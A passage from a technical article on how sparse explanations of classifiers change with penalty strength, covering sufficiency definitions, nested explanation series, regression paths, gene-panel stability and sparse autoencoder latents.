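The method starts from the full input, where the score of 2.5 already meets the target, so the penalty shrinks all three features equally until they reach about 0.76 and the score falls to 0.5. At that point, increasing x₁ raises the score at a rate of 2, while increasing x₂ or x₃ raises it at a rate of about 2.3. So x₁ shrinks further while x₂ and x₃ grow back, and the method ends at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = x₃ = 1. No small change improves on this, because offsetting a small decrease in x₂ requires an increase in x₁ that is twice as large.

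The two runs have the same penalty and no features in common. Their totals are 0.5 and 2, so the second is only a local minimum, but the solver cannot detect this. Starting each run from the previous solution instead of from scratch would probably make the explanations change less often, though partly because the solver would stay in a local minimum after a better one has appeared elsewhere.

A search that starts from a blank input can also fail completely. Without feature 1, features 2 and 3 together still give the class, but neither helps by itself, so a gradient method never leaves the blank input. This could explain why Luss and Dhurandhar report a handwritten 1 for which the contrastive method found no minimally sufficient set, but they do not give the cause, and other causes are possible.

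### The search for a loss weight

The weight c on the loss also causes jumps, because the program sets it. If c is too small, the penalties dominate and the network no longer assigns the explanation to the original class. Dhurandhar and colleagues start at c = 0.1 and run nine searches of 1,000 steps each. If the loss never falls to 0, where the original class scores as high as the highest-scoring other class, the program multiplies c by ten for the next search. Otherwise, an averaging step sets the next value. The program keeps the best result from the nine searches.

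If the squared and autoencoder terms are small, the minimiser depends only on β/c. The monotonicity proof no longer applies, because it requires a fixed loss weight and the search changes c. In a simplified search on the A, B and C example, we set the blank explanation's loss to 0.60, so that the class is lost by 0.10. This explanation has the lowest total when β/c is above 0.065. The program starts at c = 0.1, multiplies c by ten until the explanation keeps the class, and then stops.

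| β | Final c | β/c | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.02 | A, 12 pixels |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 | B, 4 pixels |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | A, 12 pixels |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | B, 4 pixels |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | A, 12 pixels |

As the nominal penalty β rises fiftyfold, the explanation alternates between the same two sets of pixels. Each time β becomes so large that the selected pixels no longer produce the class, the program raises c, which makes the effective penalty ten times weaker. Doubling β from 0.005 to 0.01 triples the number of pixels, even though every minimisation is exact.

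The full nine-round search is less crude than this. If its averaging step bisects between the last c that failed and the last that worked, then at β = 0.01 it tries c = 0.1, 1, 0.55 and 0.325, and an exact solver would find B on the fourth try. A local solver could land in a different minimum in each of those rounds. Code that Luss and Dhurandhar adapted from the contrastive method is closer to the simplified version, because it starts with c at 10 and searches over c only if it finds no sufficient explanation at that value.

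The step size may also matter. A standard gradient method for an L1 penalty shifts the values towards zero by β times the step size at each step, but the update that Dhurandhar and colleagues print shifts them by β itself. When that update stops changing a feature that lies between its limits, the gradient of the other terms has magnitude β divided by the step size. With their settings, β = 0.1 and an initial step size of 0.01, this acts like a penalty of 10, and it gets stronger as the step size decays. If the code follows the printed formula, changing the step-size schedule changes the sparsity.

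For colour photographs, the version of the method that Luss and Dhurandhar describe has an extra stage. After learning a value for each super-pixel, it ranks the super-pixels by value and adds them in order until the image regains its class. Even if the learned values changed continuously with β, the ranking would change abruptly wherever two values crossed. The penalty also doesn't directly control the final number of super-pixels, which depends on how many must be added before the class returns. If a stronger penalty moves a useful super-pixel from second place to tenth, the explanation may get denser.

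### When adding a feature loses the class

Better solvers would remove some of these jumps, but others come from the classifier. We now return to the three-feature score, but allow each feature to be only on or off.

| Features kept | Score | Class kept |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.5 | no |
| 1 | 1.5 | yes |
| 2 alone, or 3 alone | −3.5 | no |
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | −1.5 | no |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | yes |
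| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.5 | yes |

The sufficient sets are {1}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. Feature 1 is sufficient by itself, but the network no longer predicts the class when only one of the other features is added. Someone who finds {1} too sparse and asks for a sufficient explanation with exactly two features therefore gets {2, 3}, which shares no features with {1}. A path that starts from {1} and adds one feature at a time can't be sufficient at every size.

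A penalty on the number of features hides this by going straight from three features to one. If the loss is the shortfall from the full score of 2.5, the exact minimum is all three features for λ below 0.5, feature 1 for λ between 0.5 and 2, and the blank input for λ above 2. This path is nested and keeps the class until it reaches the blank input.

Luss and Dhurandhar note that a pertinent positive may be too sparse to interpret while no slightly larger explanation is sufficient. They state this for continuous features, where it needs qualifying. If the original class has a clear lead and the network's scores are continuous, a small enough addition always keeps the class. In the example, with feature 1 fully on, x₂ can rise to almost 0.5 before the class changes. The problem arises with additions large enough for a reader to notice, such as a whole word or super-pixel.

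*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2025) studies sufficiency more formally. In the paper's 2024 preprint, a set S is ε-sufficient if the model's average output, with S held at its values and the other features drawn from a reference distribution, is within ε of the original output. S is ε-super-sufficient if every larger set that contains it is also ε-sufficient. If the class in the example is coded as 0 or 1, ε is below one half, and the reference distribution always returns the baseline, then {2, 3} is super-sufficient. The smallest sufficient set, {1}, is not, because adding features to it can make it insufficient.

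A stricter definition rules out fragility. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan et al., 2026) defines S as a local sufficient reason if fixing the features in S preserves the prediction whatever values the others take. Fixing more features leaves fewer inputs to check, so adding features to a set that passes can never make it fail. In the example, {2, 3} passes but {1} does not, because switching on feature 2 without feature 3 changes the class. The smallest explanation therefore grows from one feature to two. On a real image, the test may require fixing most of the pixels, because some setting of the rest can often change the prediction.

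Between these two definitions is a probabilistic one, which measures how often the prediction survives when the other features are random. This can reduce the drop. If the features outside the set are on or off with equal probability, feature 1 preserves the class half the time, and so do features 1 and 2 together. But Bassan and colleagues show that adding a feature can still lower the score for a single input. Scores that describe the whole classifier are monotone, so adding a feature never lowers them.

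Features beyond the input can also make an explanation insufficient. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) uses a probabilistic measure that considers every instance containing the explanation, including those that contain the whole input and more. Suppose a share q of all instances contain the input, and a share r of these have a different class. Every explanation is part of the input, so these differently classed instances contain it too and count against it. No explanation can therefore be sufficient with probability above 1 − q·r. If q is 10% and r is 20%, the ceiling is 98%. For long documents or photographs, q is usually tiny, so the ceiling is close to 100%.

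### Many sufficient explanations of one prediction

The A and B of the earlier example have counterparts in real classifiers. *Multiple Explanations*, a page in the documentation of ReX, a tool for explaining image classifiers, shows a photograph of a peacock in which a small part of the tail is enough for the classification. The page adds that many other parts of the picture would probably also be enough. ReX looks for them by starting several local searches in different places, ten by default.

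In Luss and Dhurandhar's text example, a classifier correctly assigned a post about amplifiers to an electronics newsgroup. The pertinent positive had 19 words. Using another of their methods, they found that three words were enough: the stems of "amplifier", "bias" and "temperature". None of these is among the 19. As with their rising feature counts, either the L1 penalty or the solver could be responsible for this mismatch.

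The number of alternatives can be enormous. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) gives a case with n features in which one prediction has "n choose n/2" sufficient explanations (n/2 rounded down), all of the smallest possible size. They are sufficient in the strict sense, so their number is not due to the choice of baseline. For example, suppose a classifier takes a vote and returns "yes" whenever at least five of ten features are on. If all ten are on, any five features guarantee the answer and no four do, so there are 252 smallest explanations. With twenty features and a threshold of ten, there are 184,756.

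Pilgrim, Bharti and colleagues (2026) study this multiplicity in *Let Me Explain, Again*. For a path, it means the penalty often does not determine the explanation. All 252 sets in the vote have the same loss and size, so they tie at every λ. Small differences in the starting point or in rounding decide which one the solver returns, and two runs can return sets with no features in common. As with LIME's random copies, the explanation may change between two values of λ for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

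Real networks rarely produce exact ties, but near-ties have much the same effect if the difference is smaller than the solver's error. A simple check is to run the solver from several starting points at each λ before attributing a change to λ. This works only if the starting points are varied enough, since runs that all begin near a blank input may all reach the same local minimum.

### Sufficient but not necessary

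When several separate sets are each sufficient, none of them is needed for the prediction. Bharti and colleagues call a set S ε-necessary if the average output without S is within ε of the output when the model has no features. They point out that a set can be sufficient without being necessary, because the features left out of it may be important too.

The three-feature classifier is an extreme case. Feature 1 is sufficient, but features 2 and 3 keep the class when it is removed. Feature 2 is far from sufficient, since the score with feature 2 alone is −3.5, but removing it loses the class even though features 1 and 3 remain. So the smallest sufficient set, {1}, does not overlap with the smallest necessary sets, {2} and {3}.

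Bharti and colleagues prove that a sufficient set and a necessary set must overlap if the sufficient set is super-sufficient and ε is less than half the distance between the original output and the output with no features. If the two sets shared no features, removing the necessary set would leave a set that contains the sufficient one. The output would then be within ε of the original output, because the sufficient set is super-sufficient, and within ε of the featureless output, because the removed set is necessary. This is impossible because those two outputs are more than 2ε apart. In the example, {2, 3} is super-sufficient, so it shares a feature with every necessary set.

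Their proposal is to look for sets that are both. They fix a maximum size and minimise

α·(distance from sufficiency) + (1 − α)·(distance from necessity),

where α runs from 0 to 1. If the minimum is ε, the set is within ε/α of being sufficient and within ε/(1 − α) of being necessary. They report that explanations along this range can reveal important features that either criterion alone would miss. The cost is size. In the three-feature example only the full input is both sufficient and necessary, so a reader who insists on both gets no sparsity.

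The best explanation can also jump as the weight α changes. In the example, with at most one feature allowed, the best explanation is feature 2 or feature 3 when α is below one half, and feature 1 when α is above it.

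## Ways to nest explanations, and what nesting costs

Luss and Dhurandhar's path-sufficient method builds a series of sufficient explanations, from dense to sparse. It caps every feature at the value it had in the previous, denser explanation, so a feature that has dropped to zero cannot return, and it accepts only explanations that keep the class. Other constructions also give nested or nearly nested explanations, but with different guarantees.

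| Construction | Are the supports nested? | Does every explanation keep the class? |
|---|---|---|
| Score the features once and cut the ranking at different lengths | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Remove one feature at a time while the class holds | Yes | Yes |
| Let coefficients move only one way as the penalty weakens | Yes, if values cannot be negative | Not guaranteed |
| Optimise one ordering for all sizes at once | Yes | Not guaranteed |
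| Solve a separate problem for each budget | Not guaranteed | Only if the method requires it |
| Start each solve from the previous solution | Not guaranteed | Only if the method requires it |

Nesting has a cost whenever the best explanation with one feature is not part of the best explanation with two.

### Cutting one ranking

Cutting one ranking at different lengths always nests, but nothing checks that the top two features work without the third.

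The classifier with score −0.5 + 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 3x₃ + 7x₂x₃ shows how this can fail. Removing feature 1 from the full input lowers the score by 2, and removing either of the others lowers it by 4. Ranking features by these drops puts features 2 and 3 first. Together they keep the class, but either one alone gives a score of −3.5. Ranking features by their scores alone puts feature 1 first, which keeps the class by itself but loses it when either other feature is added. No ranking works at both sizes, because feature 1 is the only single feature that keeps the class and features 2 and 3 are the only pair that does.

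The ranking also depends on the explanation size used to optimise the scores. Sunger and colleagues compared mask budgets from 75% down to 10% of the image's non-zero pixels. They inserted and deleted pixels in order of mask value and found that budgets below 50% did worse. A 10% budget gives the other 90% of those pixels a mask value of zero, so their order in the test is arbitrary, which may partly explain the worse results.

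### Removing one feature at a time

Input reduction, which Luss and Dhurandhar ran as a comparison, deletes words one by one as long as the class does not change. The supports are nested, and every intermediate text keeps the class. Trying every possible deletion at each step takes 5,035 queries to get from 100 words to five, which takes little compute for most classifiers.

The procedure can stop before it finds the smallest explanation. In the three-feature classifier, it can remove feature 1 from the full input, but removing feature 2 or feature 3 loses the class. After removing feature 1, it can't remove anything else, so it stops at {2, 3}, although feature 1 alone would have been enough. To reach {1}, it would have to remove features 2 and 3 in a single step.

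Input reduction can also delete too much, as when it removed every word of the post in the car newsgroup. For a post from a medical newsgroup that the classifier had assigned to Christianity, it left six words, including "needless", "later" and "woman". Luss and Dhurandhar find no clear explanation in these words, and note that people often think of input reduction as a tool for adversarial attacks because it finds such spurious explanations. Each deletion only has to preserve the class, and the classifier assigns some class to any text, however unnatural. A reader can go back to a longer text in the series, but that text also depends on which words the method had already deleted.

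### Coefficients that do not turn back

For linear surrogates, one can restrict how the coefficients move. Hastie, Taylor and colleagues (2007), in *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso*, analyse a simple procedure that does this:

1. Set every coefficient to zero, so that the residual is y.
2. Find the feature most correlated with the residual.
3. Move its coefficient by a small amount ε, up if the correlation is positive and down if it is negative.
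4. Update the residual and repeat from step 2 until no feature has any correlation with it.

As the step size ε shrinks to zero, the coefficients in forward stagewise regression follow straight lines between breakpoints, as they do in the lasso. Between breakpoints, the lasso moves the active coefficients in the direction of a least-squares fit to the residual. Forward stagewise regression also uses a least-squares fit, but doesn't let any coefficient move against the sign of its feature's correlation with the residual. As a result, it often holds a coefficient still where the lasso would shrink it.

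In the earlier regression, y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.1·x₃, both methods first raise the coefficient of x₃ to 0.4. The lasso then shrinks it to zero as the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ grow. Forward stagewise regression leaves it at 0.4 while the other two rise to 0.636. By then x₃ has a negative correlation with the residual, as large in magnitude as the positive correlations of x₁ and x₂, so its coefficient starts to fall, passing through zero to reach −0.1.

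The coefficient of x₃ does eventually reverse direction. Hastie and colleagues call the path monotone in a larger space, where each feature and its negative are separate features with non-negative coefficients. There, x₃ stays at 0.4 while its negative grows from 0 to 0.5, so the ordinary coefficient, which is the difference between them, falls from 0.4 to −0.1. The support therefore loses x₃ only at the single point where the two cancel, whereas the lasso leaves x₃ out for every λ between 0.14 and 0.013. If values cannot be negative, as in a mask, there are no negative copies, and the path is fully nested.

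The restriction reduces accuracy. When forward stagewise regression reaches coefficients of 0.636, 0.636 and 0.4, its squared error is 0.078. The lasso solution with the same L1 norm has an error of 0.024 and uses only x₁ and x₂. Hastie and colleagues prove that the lasso always reduces the error fastest per unit of L1 norm, while forward stagewise regression reduces it fastest per unit of distance that the coefficients travel. These measures differ because shrinking a coefficient lowers the L1 norm but adds to the distance travelled.

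Nesting may sacrifice little in practice. In a simulation with ten predictors, Hastie and colleagues found that the two methods had different coefficient paths, but their fitted curves looked much alike. Nesting sacrifices nothing when the features are thresholds on one variable, such as "older than 40" and "older than 50". Hastie and colleagues prove that the lasso path for these features is already monotone, even though they are correlated.

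Unlike the lasso, forward stagewise regression has no known objective that a program could minimise at a single point on the path, so the program has to follow the path from the start. Hastie and colleagues tested whether, among all monotone paths, forward stagewise has the lowest total error along its path. In their simulation it did better than the exact solution at first, but worse later.

### One ordering for every size

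Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, optimise the ranking itself. They define the distortion D(s) of a mask s as the expected squared change in the classifier's score when random noise replaces whatever the mask leaves out. Write p_k for a list of k ones followed by n − k zeros, and Π for a permutation matrix, which puts the n features in some order. Then Πp_k is the mask that keeps the first k features of that order, and the best ordering minimises the average distortion over all sizes:

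(1/(n − 1)) · Σ D(Πp_k), summed over k from 1 to n − 1.

There are far too many orderings to try, so Macdonald and colleagues let Π be any matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to one. Such a matrix is a weighted average of orderings. They then use a stochastic version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of sizes k at random (40 in their experiments).
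2. Compute the gradient of D(Πp_k) with respect to Π for each size, and average the gradients.
3. Find the single ordering V that most reduces the distortion according to this average gradient. This is a standard assignment problem, matching features to positions.
4. Replace Π with Π + η(V − Π), where η = 1/√(t + 1) at step t.

The mask Πp_k is the sum of the first k columns of Π, which has no negative entries. Increasing k therefore never lowers a feature's mask value, so the masks form a monotone path and are nested. This holds even if the algorithm stops early or finds a poor local minimum. However, the mask for size k may spread its total weight of k over more than k features, and nothing requires it to preserve the class.

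The matrix is also large. It has about 615,000 entries for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, and would have nearly 23 billion for each colour photograph in the same study, which has 150,528 values. For the photographs, Macdonald and colleagues instead solved separate problems at 15 budgets, averaged the masks and ranked the features by the average.

The test of the rankings kept more and more of the top features and filled the rest with noise. On 50 digits, a mask optimised for one budget gave low distortion at that size but higher distortion at others. The ranking from averaged masks came close to the best single-budget mask across the range, and the directly optimised ordering did best overall. So cutting off a ranking works better if the ranking is based on many mask sizes.

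### Budgets and starting points

A budget can produce explanations of sizes that a penalty skips, such as the eight-pixel explanation C. But explanations found separately for different budgets need not be nested, as the regression example showed.

In the solver that Sunger and colleagues use, nesting can be lost between rounds. The solver keeps three versions of the mask. Gradient descent adjusts the first to suit the classifier, the second keeps only the largest values up to the budget, and the third clips values to between 0 and 1. Over 50 rounds the solver pulls the three together. Applying two budgets to the same mask would put the smaller selection inside the larger one. But the next round of gradient descent would then start from a different mask for each budget, and after 50 rounds the two solutions may emphasise different vessels. Fong and colleagues likewise solve a new problem for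 each area when they compute extremal perturbations, so a 5% mask can cover pixels that the 10% mask leaves out.

Solutions computed separately are sometimes nearly nested anyway. Macdonald and colleagues limited the L1 norm of their masks and found that larger budgets added pixels without much changing the ones already selected. For a photograph of a monkey, the small masks covered parts of the face and body, and the larger ones added more of the body and the tail. Luss and Dhurandhar found pertinent positives much less stable. One possible reason for the difference is that Macdonald and colleagues' distortion measure averages the score over many random backgrounds, which may smooth out some of the narrow local minima that remain with a single blank background. The two methods also differ in their solvers and losses, so this comparison cannot show which difference is responsible.

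A warm start, which begins each solve from the previous solution, encourages similar explanations with little computation. It does not change the answer to a convex problem with a unique solution, so a warm-started lasso still drops x₃ at λ = 0.14. For a neural network it can change the answer, which may then depend on whether the sweep raises or lowers the penalty.

The continuous version of the three-feature classifier shows this if the L1 norm has weight λ instead of one. Starting from the full input with a weak penalty, gradient descent again settles on features 2 and 3. As λ rises, this solution remains a local minimum until λ = 4, where the explanation collapses to the blank input. If the sweep instead starts from the blank input with a strong penalty and lowers λ, feature 1 enters at λ = 2 and remains the only feature, however weak the penalty becomes. Each sweep gives a nested path,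 so either one alone would make the explanation look very stable, but for every λ below 2 the two sweeps give explanations with no features in common.

Running the sweep in both directions is therefore a useful check. If the results agree, the starting point probably had little influence.

### The cost in the regression example

The regression example is small enough to compare every nested series. The table gives the squared error after refitting the coefficients without a penalty.

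| Series | One feature | Two features |
|---|---|---|
| Best at each size, not nested | x₃: 0.56 | x₁ and x₂: 0.0028 |
| Nested from the sparse end | x₃: 0.56 | x₃ and x₁: 0.4375 |
| Nested from the dense end | x₁: 0.8864 | x₁ and x₂: 0.0028 |

Starting from the sparse end fixes x₃ as the first feature. The best second feature is then x₁ or x₂, and either choice misses the part of y that depends on the other. Starting from the dense end keeps the nearly perfect pair, x₁ and x₂, but the single-feature explanation then has to use one of them, and its error is 58% higher than with x₃.

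The better nested series depends on how much weight each explanation size gets. With equal weight on the two sizes, the average error is 0.499 for the series built from the sparse end and 0.445 for the one built from the dense end, so an ordering that minimises the average error would put x₃ last. The series built from the sparse end is better when the one-feature explanation gets more than 57% of the weight.

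### Pricing a whole path

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, treat this choice in general. They describe a model as a series of steps, each a small change that a person can follow, and they charge for the error after every step. With c_k for the error after step k, a path of K steps costs

γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + … + γᴷ·c_K.

γ sets how much the later steps count. A very large γ favours the model that needs the fewest steps, regardless of the errors along the way. A γ close to zero favours the greedy path, which takes the best first step, then the best second step given the first, and so on. In the regression example, each of the two steps adds a feature and refits all coefficients. The series from the sparse end has a lower weighted error when γ is below 0.75, and the series from the dense end has a lower one when γ is above 0.75.

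Instead of powers of γ, the weights can be the probabilities that a person will choose each size, as Bertsimas and colleagues suggest. The path then minimises the expected error. With these weights, the 57% threshold above means that the series should begin with x₃ if more than 57% of the readers who stop at one or two features stop at one.

The paper's example predicts a child's age from height and weight, which have a correlation of 0.9. With all variables normalised, the best fit is 2.12 times height minus 0.94 times weight, and its error is 0.25. By default, each step changes only one coefficient. Setting height's coefficient to 2.12 first gives an error of 1.13, which falls to 0.25 once weight is added. The greedy path starts with the best coefficient for height alone, which gives an error of 0.42, but adding weight then lowers the error only to 0.39.

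With just two features, both of these paths have the same nested supports. The extra error comes from keeping the first coefficient fixed, not from nesting. If the second step could refit both coefficients, the errors would be 0.42 and then 0.25, and there would be no trade-off. Bertsimas and colleagues also allow steps that refit, which turn the problem into one of ordering the features. A reader may reasonably want either rule. Fixed values make a series easier to follow, since each step adds one fact and changes nothing else, but they lead to larger errors. In the three-feature example, adding x₁ to x₃ without refitting leaves an error of 0.48 instead of 0.44.

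A companion paper by the same group, *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (2019), gives two ways to find the optimal path of a fixed length. Integer programming finds the exact optimum for small problems. For larger ones, a local search picks one step at random, tries every feature in that position, and recomputes all the values each time. In the paper's test, the local search came within 0.02% of the exact optimum.

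### How bad nesting can get

Research on projects that must be useful at every stage of construction also provides worst-case bounds on how much value nesting loses. Suppose each set of features S has a value f(S), such as the amount by which it reduces the squared error. A nested series has a competitive ratio of ρ if, at every size, the value of the best set is at most ρ times the value of the set in the series. A ratio of 1 means that nesting loses no value at any size.

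The strongest bounds assume that f is never negative, that adding a feature never lowers it, and that f is submodular, meaning that a feature adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it. Adding the feature that raises f most at each step then guarantees a ratio of at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.582. Each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the value of the best set of size k, because some feature in that set would close that much. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the gap is left, or less than 37%.

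Bienkowski, Blikstad and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Submodular Maximization*, improve this to 1.373, so some nested series always has at least 73% of the best possible value at every size. Their algorithm works in phases. If the last phase aimed at the best set of size k′, the next one picks the larger size k that maximises

(OPT(k) − OPT(k′))/k,

where OPT(k) is the value of the best set of size k. It then adds the missing features of that set, most valuable first. The algorithm needs the best set for every size, which is usually too expensive to compute, so the result mainly proves that a good series exists. Bienkowski and colleagues also construct a problem in which no nested series has a ratio below 1.25.

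The regression example does not meet all of these assumptions. Its value is non-negative and never falls when a feature is added, but it is not submodular, because x₁ can help a larger set more than a smaller one. Adding x₁ to {x₃} reduces the error by 0.1225, while adding it to {x₂, x₃} reduces the error by 0.4375. The ratio is 1.326 for the series from the sparse end and 1.369 for the series from the dense end. Both are below 1.373, but the theorem does not guarantee this for the example.

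Weaker assumptions give weaker bounds. In the example, the value of two sets combined is never more than the sum of their separate values. Bienkowski and colleagues cite an algorithm that guarantees a ratio of 3.414 for all such problems, so this bound applies to the example. *General Bounds for Incremental Maximization* (2017) covers another broad class, which includes matching and packing problems. It gives an algorithm with a ratio of 2.618 and shows that the greedy method can be arbitrarily bad for this class. *Incremental Maximization via Continuization* (Disser, Klimm and colleagues, 2023) presents strong evidence that 2.618 is the best possible ratio for the same class without randomisation, and gives a randomised algorithm that achieves 1.772.

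These bounds are of limited use for explanations because they compare values, and a modest ratio of values can correspond to a huge ratio of errors. At two features, the series from the sparse end has 75% of the best possible value but 156 times the smallest possible error. Neural networks also often violate the bounds' assumption that adding a feature never lowers the value. In the three-feature classifier, adding feature 2 to feature 1 means the classifier no longer predicts the class being explained, so none of the bounds applies to its score.

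### Alternatives that one series hides

A nested series can also make arbitrary choices look meaningful. x₁ alone and x₂ alone have exactly the same error, but the series from the dense end has x₁ alone, then x₁ with x₂, only because of how the program breaks ties. A reader would naturally conclude that x₁ matters more. In the vote where any five of ten features guarantee the answer, all 3,628,800 orderings of the features are equally good, but a single series includes only one of them, which then looks like a ranking.

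Averaging masks from several budgets can also mix features from different sufficient sets. If half of the masks use one sufficient set and half use another, the features in both sets get similar scores. Keeping only the top few features may then select some from each set, and this mixture may not preserve the predicted class even though either full set would.

For greedy removal, one remedy is to rerun the procedure on the features it discarded. In the three-feature classifier, the first run ends with features 2 and 3 and discards feature 1. The second run starts from feature 1 alone, which keeps the class and is the smaller explanation. Repeating this until the discarded features no longer give the class produces several separate explanations, each with its own nested series. This method cannot find overlapping explanations, such as two sets that share one essential word.

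## When the penalty is applied during training

So far, the classifier has stayed the same while the penalty on its explanation changed. When the penalty is part of training, each penalty strength produces a new model or a new explainer. Two explanations on the path can then differ because the models themselves work differently, and in that case smoothing the path would make the explanations less accurate.

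The guarantee about size is weaker here. Training minimises a loss and a penalty averaged over many inputs, so at exact minima the average size cannot rise as the penalty increases, but the explanation of a single input can still grow. If one input's explanation shrinks from nine features to four while another's grows from three to five, the average falls from 6 to 4.5. Neural network training also rarely finds exact minima, and its result depends on the random starting weights, so two runs at the same penalty strength can give different explanations.

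### Gene panels from 10,000 models

Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, measured such a path using logistic regressions, which are simple enough to avoid that last problem. The models distinguish tumours from normal tissue across many cancers, using 1,000 genes. Bensmail fitted them at 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the data into training and test sets, so within a split only the penalty changes. Bensmail reports the strength as C, the inverse of λ, so a small C means a strong penalty. C ranges from 0.001 to 1,000.

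The L2 penalty, which is the sum of the squared coefficients, shrinks coefficients without setting them to exactly zero, so even the most strongly regularised model can use all 1,000 genes. The sparsity comes from a cut-off applied after training. Bensmail explained every model separately with LIME and SHAP, which both score each feature's contribution to the output. She averaged the scores over 200 test patients near the decision boundary and kept the top 50 genes as a panel. Because every panel has 50 genes, one can contain another only if the two are identical.

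For given data and C, each of these regressions has a single optimum, so its coefficients change continuously as C changes. But the panel changes by one gene whenever the 50th and 51st genes swap ranks.

To measure how fast the explanations changed, Bensmail placed each model on a line from the average explanation at the ten smallest values of C to the average at the ten largest. Moving from 10% to 90% of the way along this line took 3.0 decades (factors of ten) of C with LIME and 2.3 with SHAP. The same measure gives about one decade for a simulated switch and about four for a change spread evenly over the whole range, so the real change was gradual but concentrated in part of the range. Most of it had happened by C = 1, the default for logistic regression in the Python library scikit-learn.

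The strongly and weakly regularised models differ in mean accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but some of their top genes differ. HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits under strong regularisation and in none under weak regularisation, while CCK was in the top 50 in 2 splits under strong regularisation and 87 under weak. The overlap that Bensmail reports between the two extremes works out to about 34 shared genes out of 50. She also found no biological pathways that consistently separated the two extremes, so the differences in genes do not clearly indicate different biology.

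Bensmail treats models within one percentage point of each other as interchangeable. But the strongly regularised models were more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits, so someone choosing on accuracy alone would usually prefer them, though the advantage is small.

The way the L2 penalty works may explain why the genes change. When the penalty is very strong, each coefficient is roughly proportional to that gene's own association with the outcome, whereas under a weak penalty it reflects what the gene adds to a model that already includes all the others. Bensmail's checks across 30 tissue sites are consistent with this explanation. Of the twelve genes most typical of the strong end, ten separated tumour from normal in the same direction at a majority of sites, compared with only five of the twelve most typical of the weak end.

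### Averaging over the grid

Researchers who fit models at several penalties often average the explanations and report the top features of the average. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers doing this. Each drew ten splits, fit models at ten values of C between 0.01 and 10 on each split, averaged the 100 resulting explanations and kept the top 50 genes.

On average, 41 of those 50 genes were also in the panel of the closest single model among the 100. That model typically had a C of about 0.02, although the grid was centred on 0.32. Bensmail then moved the grid along the path, keeping its width the same. The last two columns show how many of the genes that were reliably in the top 50 at only one end of the path remained in the averaged panel.

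| Centre of grid (C) | C of the closest model | Strong-end genes kept (of 11) | Weak-end genes kept (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.033 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16% | 100% |

Across 350 simulated researchers, the centre of the grid had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the C of the closest model. So the averaged panel mostly describes one part of the path, and the choice of grid determines which part.

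Only one of the ten values in the original grid lies in the range that defines the strong end (C ≤ 0.016), while seven lie in the weak range, above 0.081. HMGCS2 is important at the strong end, but the other models outweigh the strong-end model in the average, and HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 averaged panels.

Averaging also produced combinations of genes that no fitted model had. For 43 of the 50 researchers, the averaged panel covered the genes typical of both ends of the penalty range more fully than any of the 100 models used to make it. Averaging masks from different budgets can cause the same mixing. The accuracy of the individual models doesn't show how accurate a model with the panel's genes as its top genes would be, and nobody has tested such a model.

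The choice of grid could change which experiments a laboratory runs. Bensmail compared grids centred on C = 0.01 and C = 10, whose models differed in mean accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. On average, the two grids shared 6.8 of their ten highest-ranked genes. After she removed the 25 genes that are typical of both ends, they shared 2.4 of the next ten.

Selecting genes by how often they recur has a different weakness, because it removes genes that are specific to one part of the path. Keeping only genes that were in the top 50 of at least 70% of a researcher's models gave a list of 24. All 24 appeared together in a real model, but the list contained none of the 11 strong-end genes.

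These numbers come from one dataset and one way of averaging, in which positive and negative scores for a gene can cancel. Many studies average absolute values instead, but Bensmail did not test that method. Either way, a reader could compare panels from three or four values of C and see that the genes change, which a single average cannot show.

### Selecting latents from a fixed dictionary

Training can also apply the penalty to an explainer while the network it explains stays fixed. A sparse autoencoder is an explainer of this kind. It takes a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and rewrites them as a combination of a few learned features, called latents. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes a list of latent values a, and the decoder turns them back into an approximation of x:

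a = σ(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec·a + b

The function σ sets most values to zero and leaves the rest positive. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, and together the columns form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than x has dimensions. People interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ and limits how many latents are active, either with a penalty or with a top-k rule that keeps only the k highest values.

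If the dictionary and the scores stay fixed, the top-k rule selects from the same ranking for every k, so its explanations are nested. The remaining latents keep their values as k decreases, so the path is monotone, but each removed latent drops abruptly from its full value to zero when k falls below its rank.

Raising k may eventually stop adding active latents. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out that at large k the last selected scores are often negative, and the autoencoder sets negative values to zero. The paper also measures each active latent's margin, the gap between its score and the cut-off. Rephrasing the text or slightly lowering k can deactivate a latent with a small margin.

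Truncating the explanation in this way has the same weakness as cutting any ranking: an autoencoder trained with 40 active latents has not learned to reconstruct activations from its top 20. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes HierarchicalTopK as training one autoencoder across several sparsity budgets, which addresses this weakness. If it uses the same scores at every budget, each smaller explanation is contained in the larger ones, and the autoencoder has been trained at each size. *SoftSAE* (2026) instead learns a different k for each input, on the grounds that complex inputs need more latents than simple ones.

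### Retraining at another sparsity

People usually train a separate autoencoder for each sparsity setting, so latent 17 in one dictionary may have nothing to do with latent 17 in another. One has to match latents across dictionaries, for example by comparing their directions, before asking whether the supports are nested.

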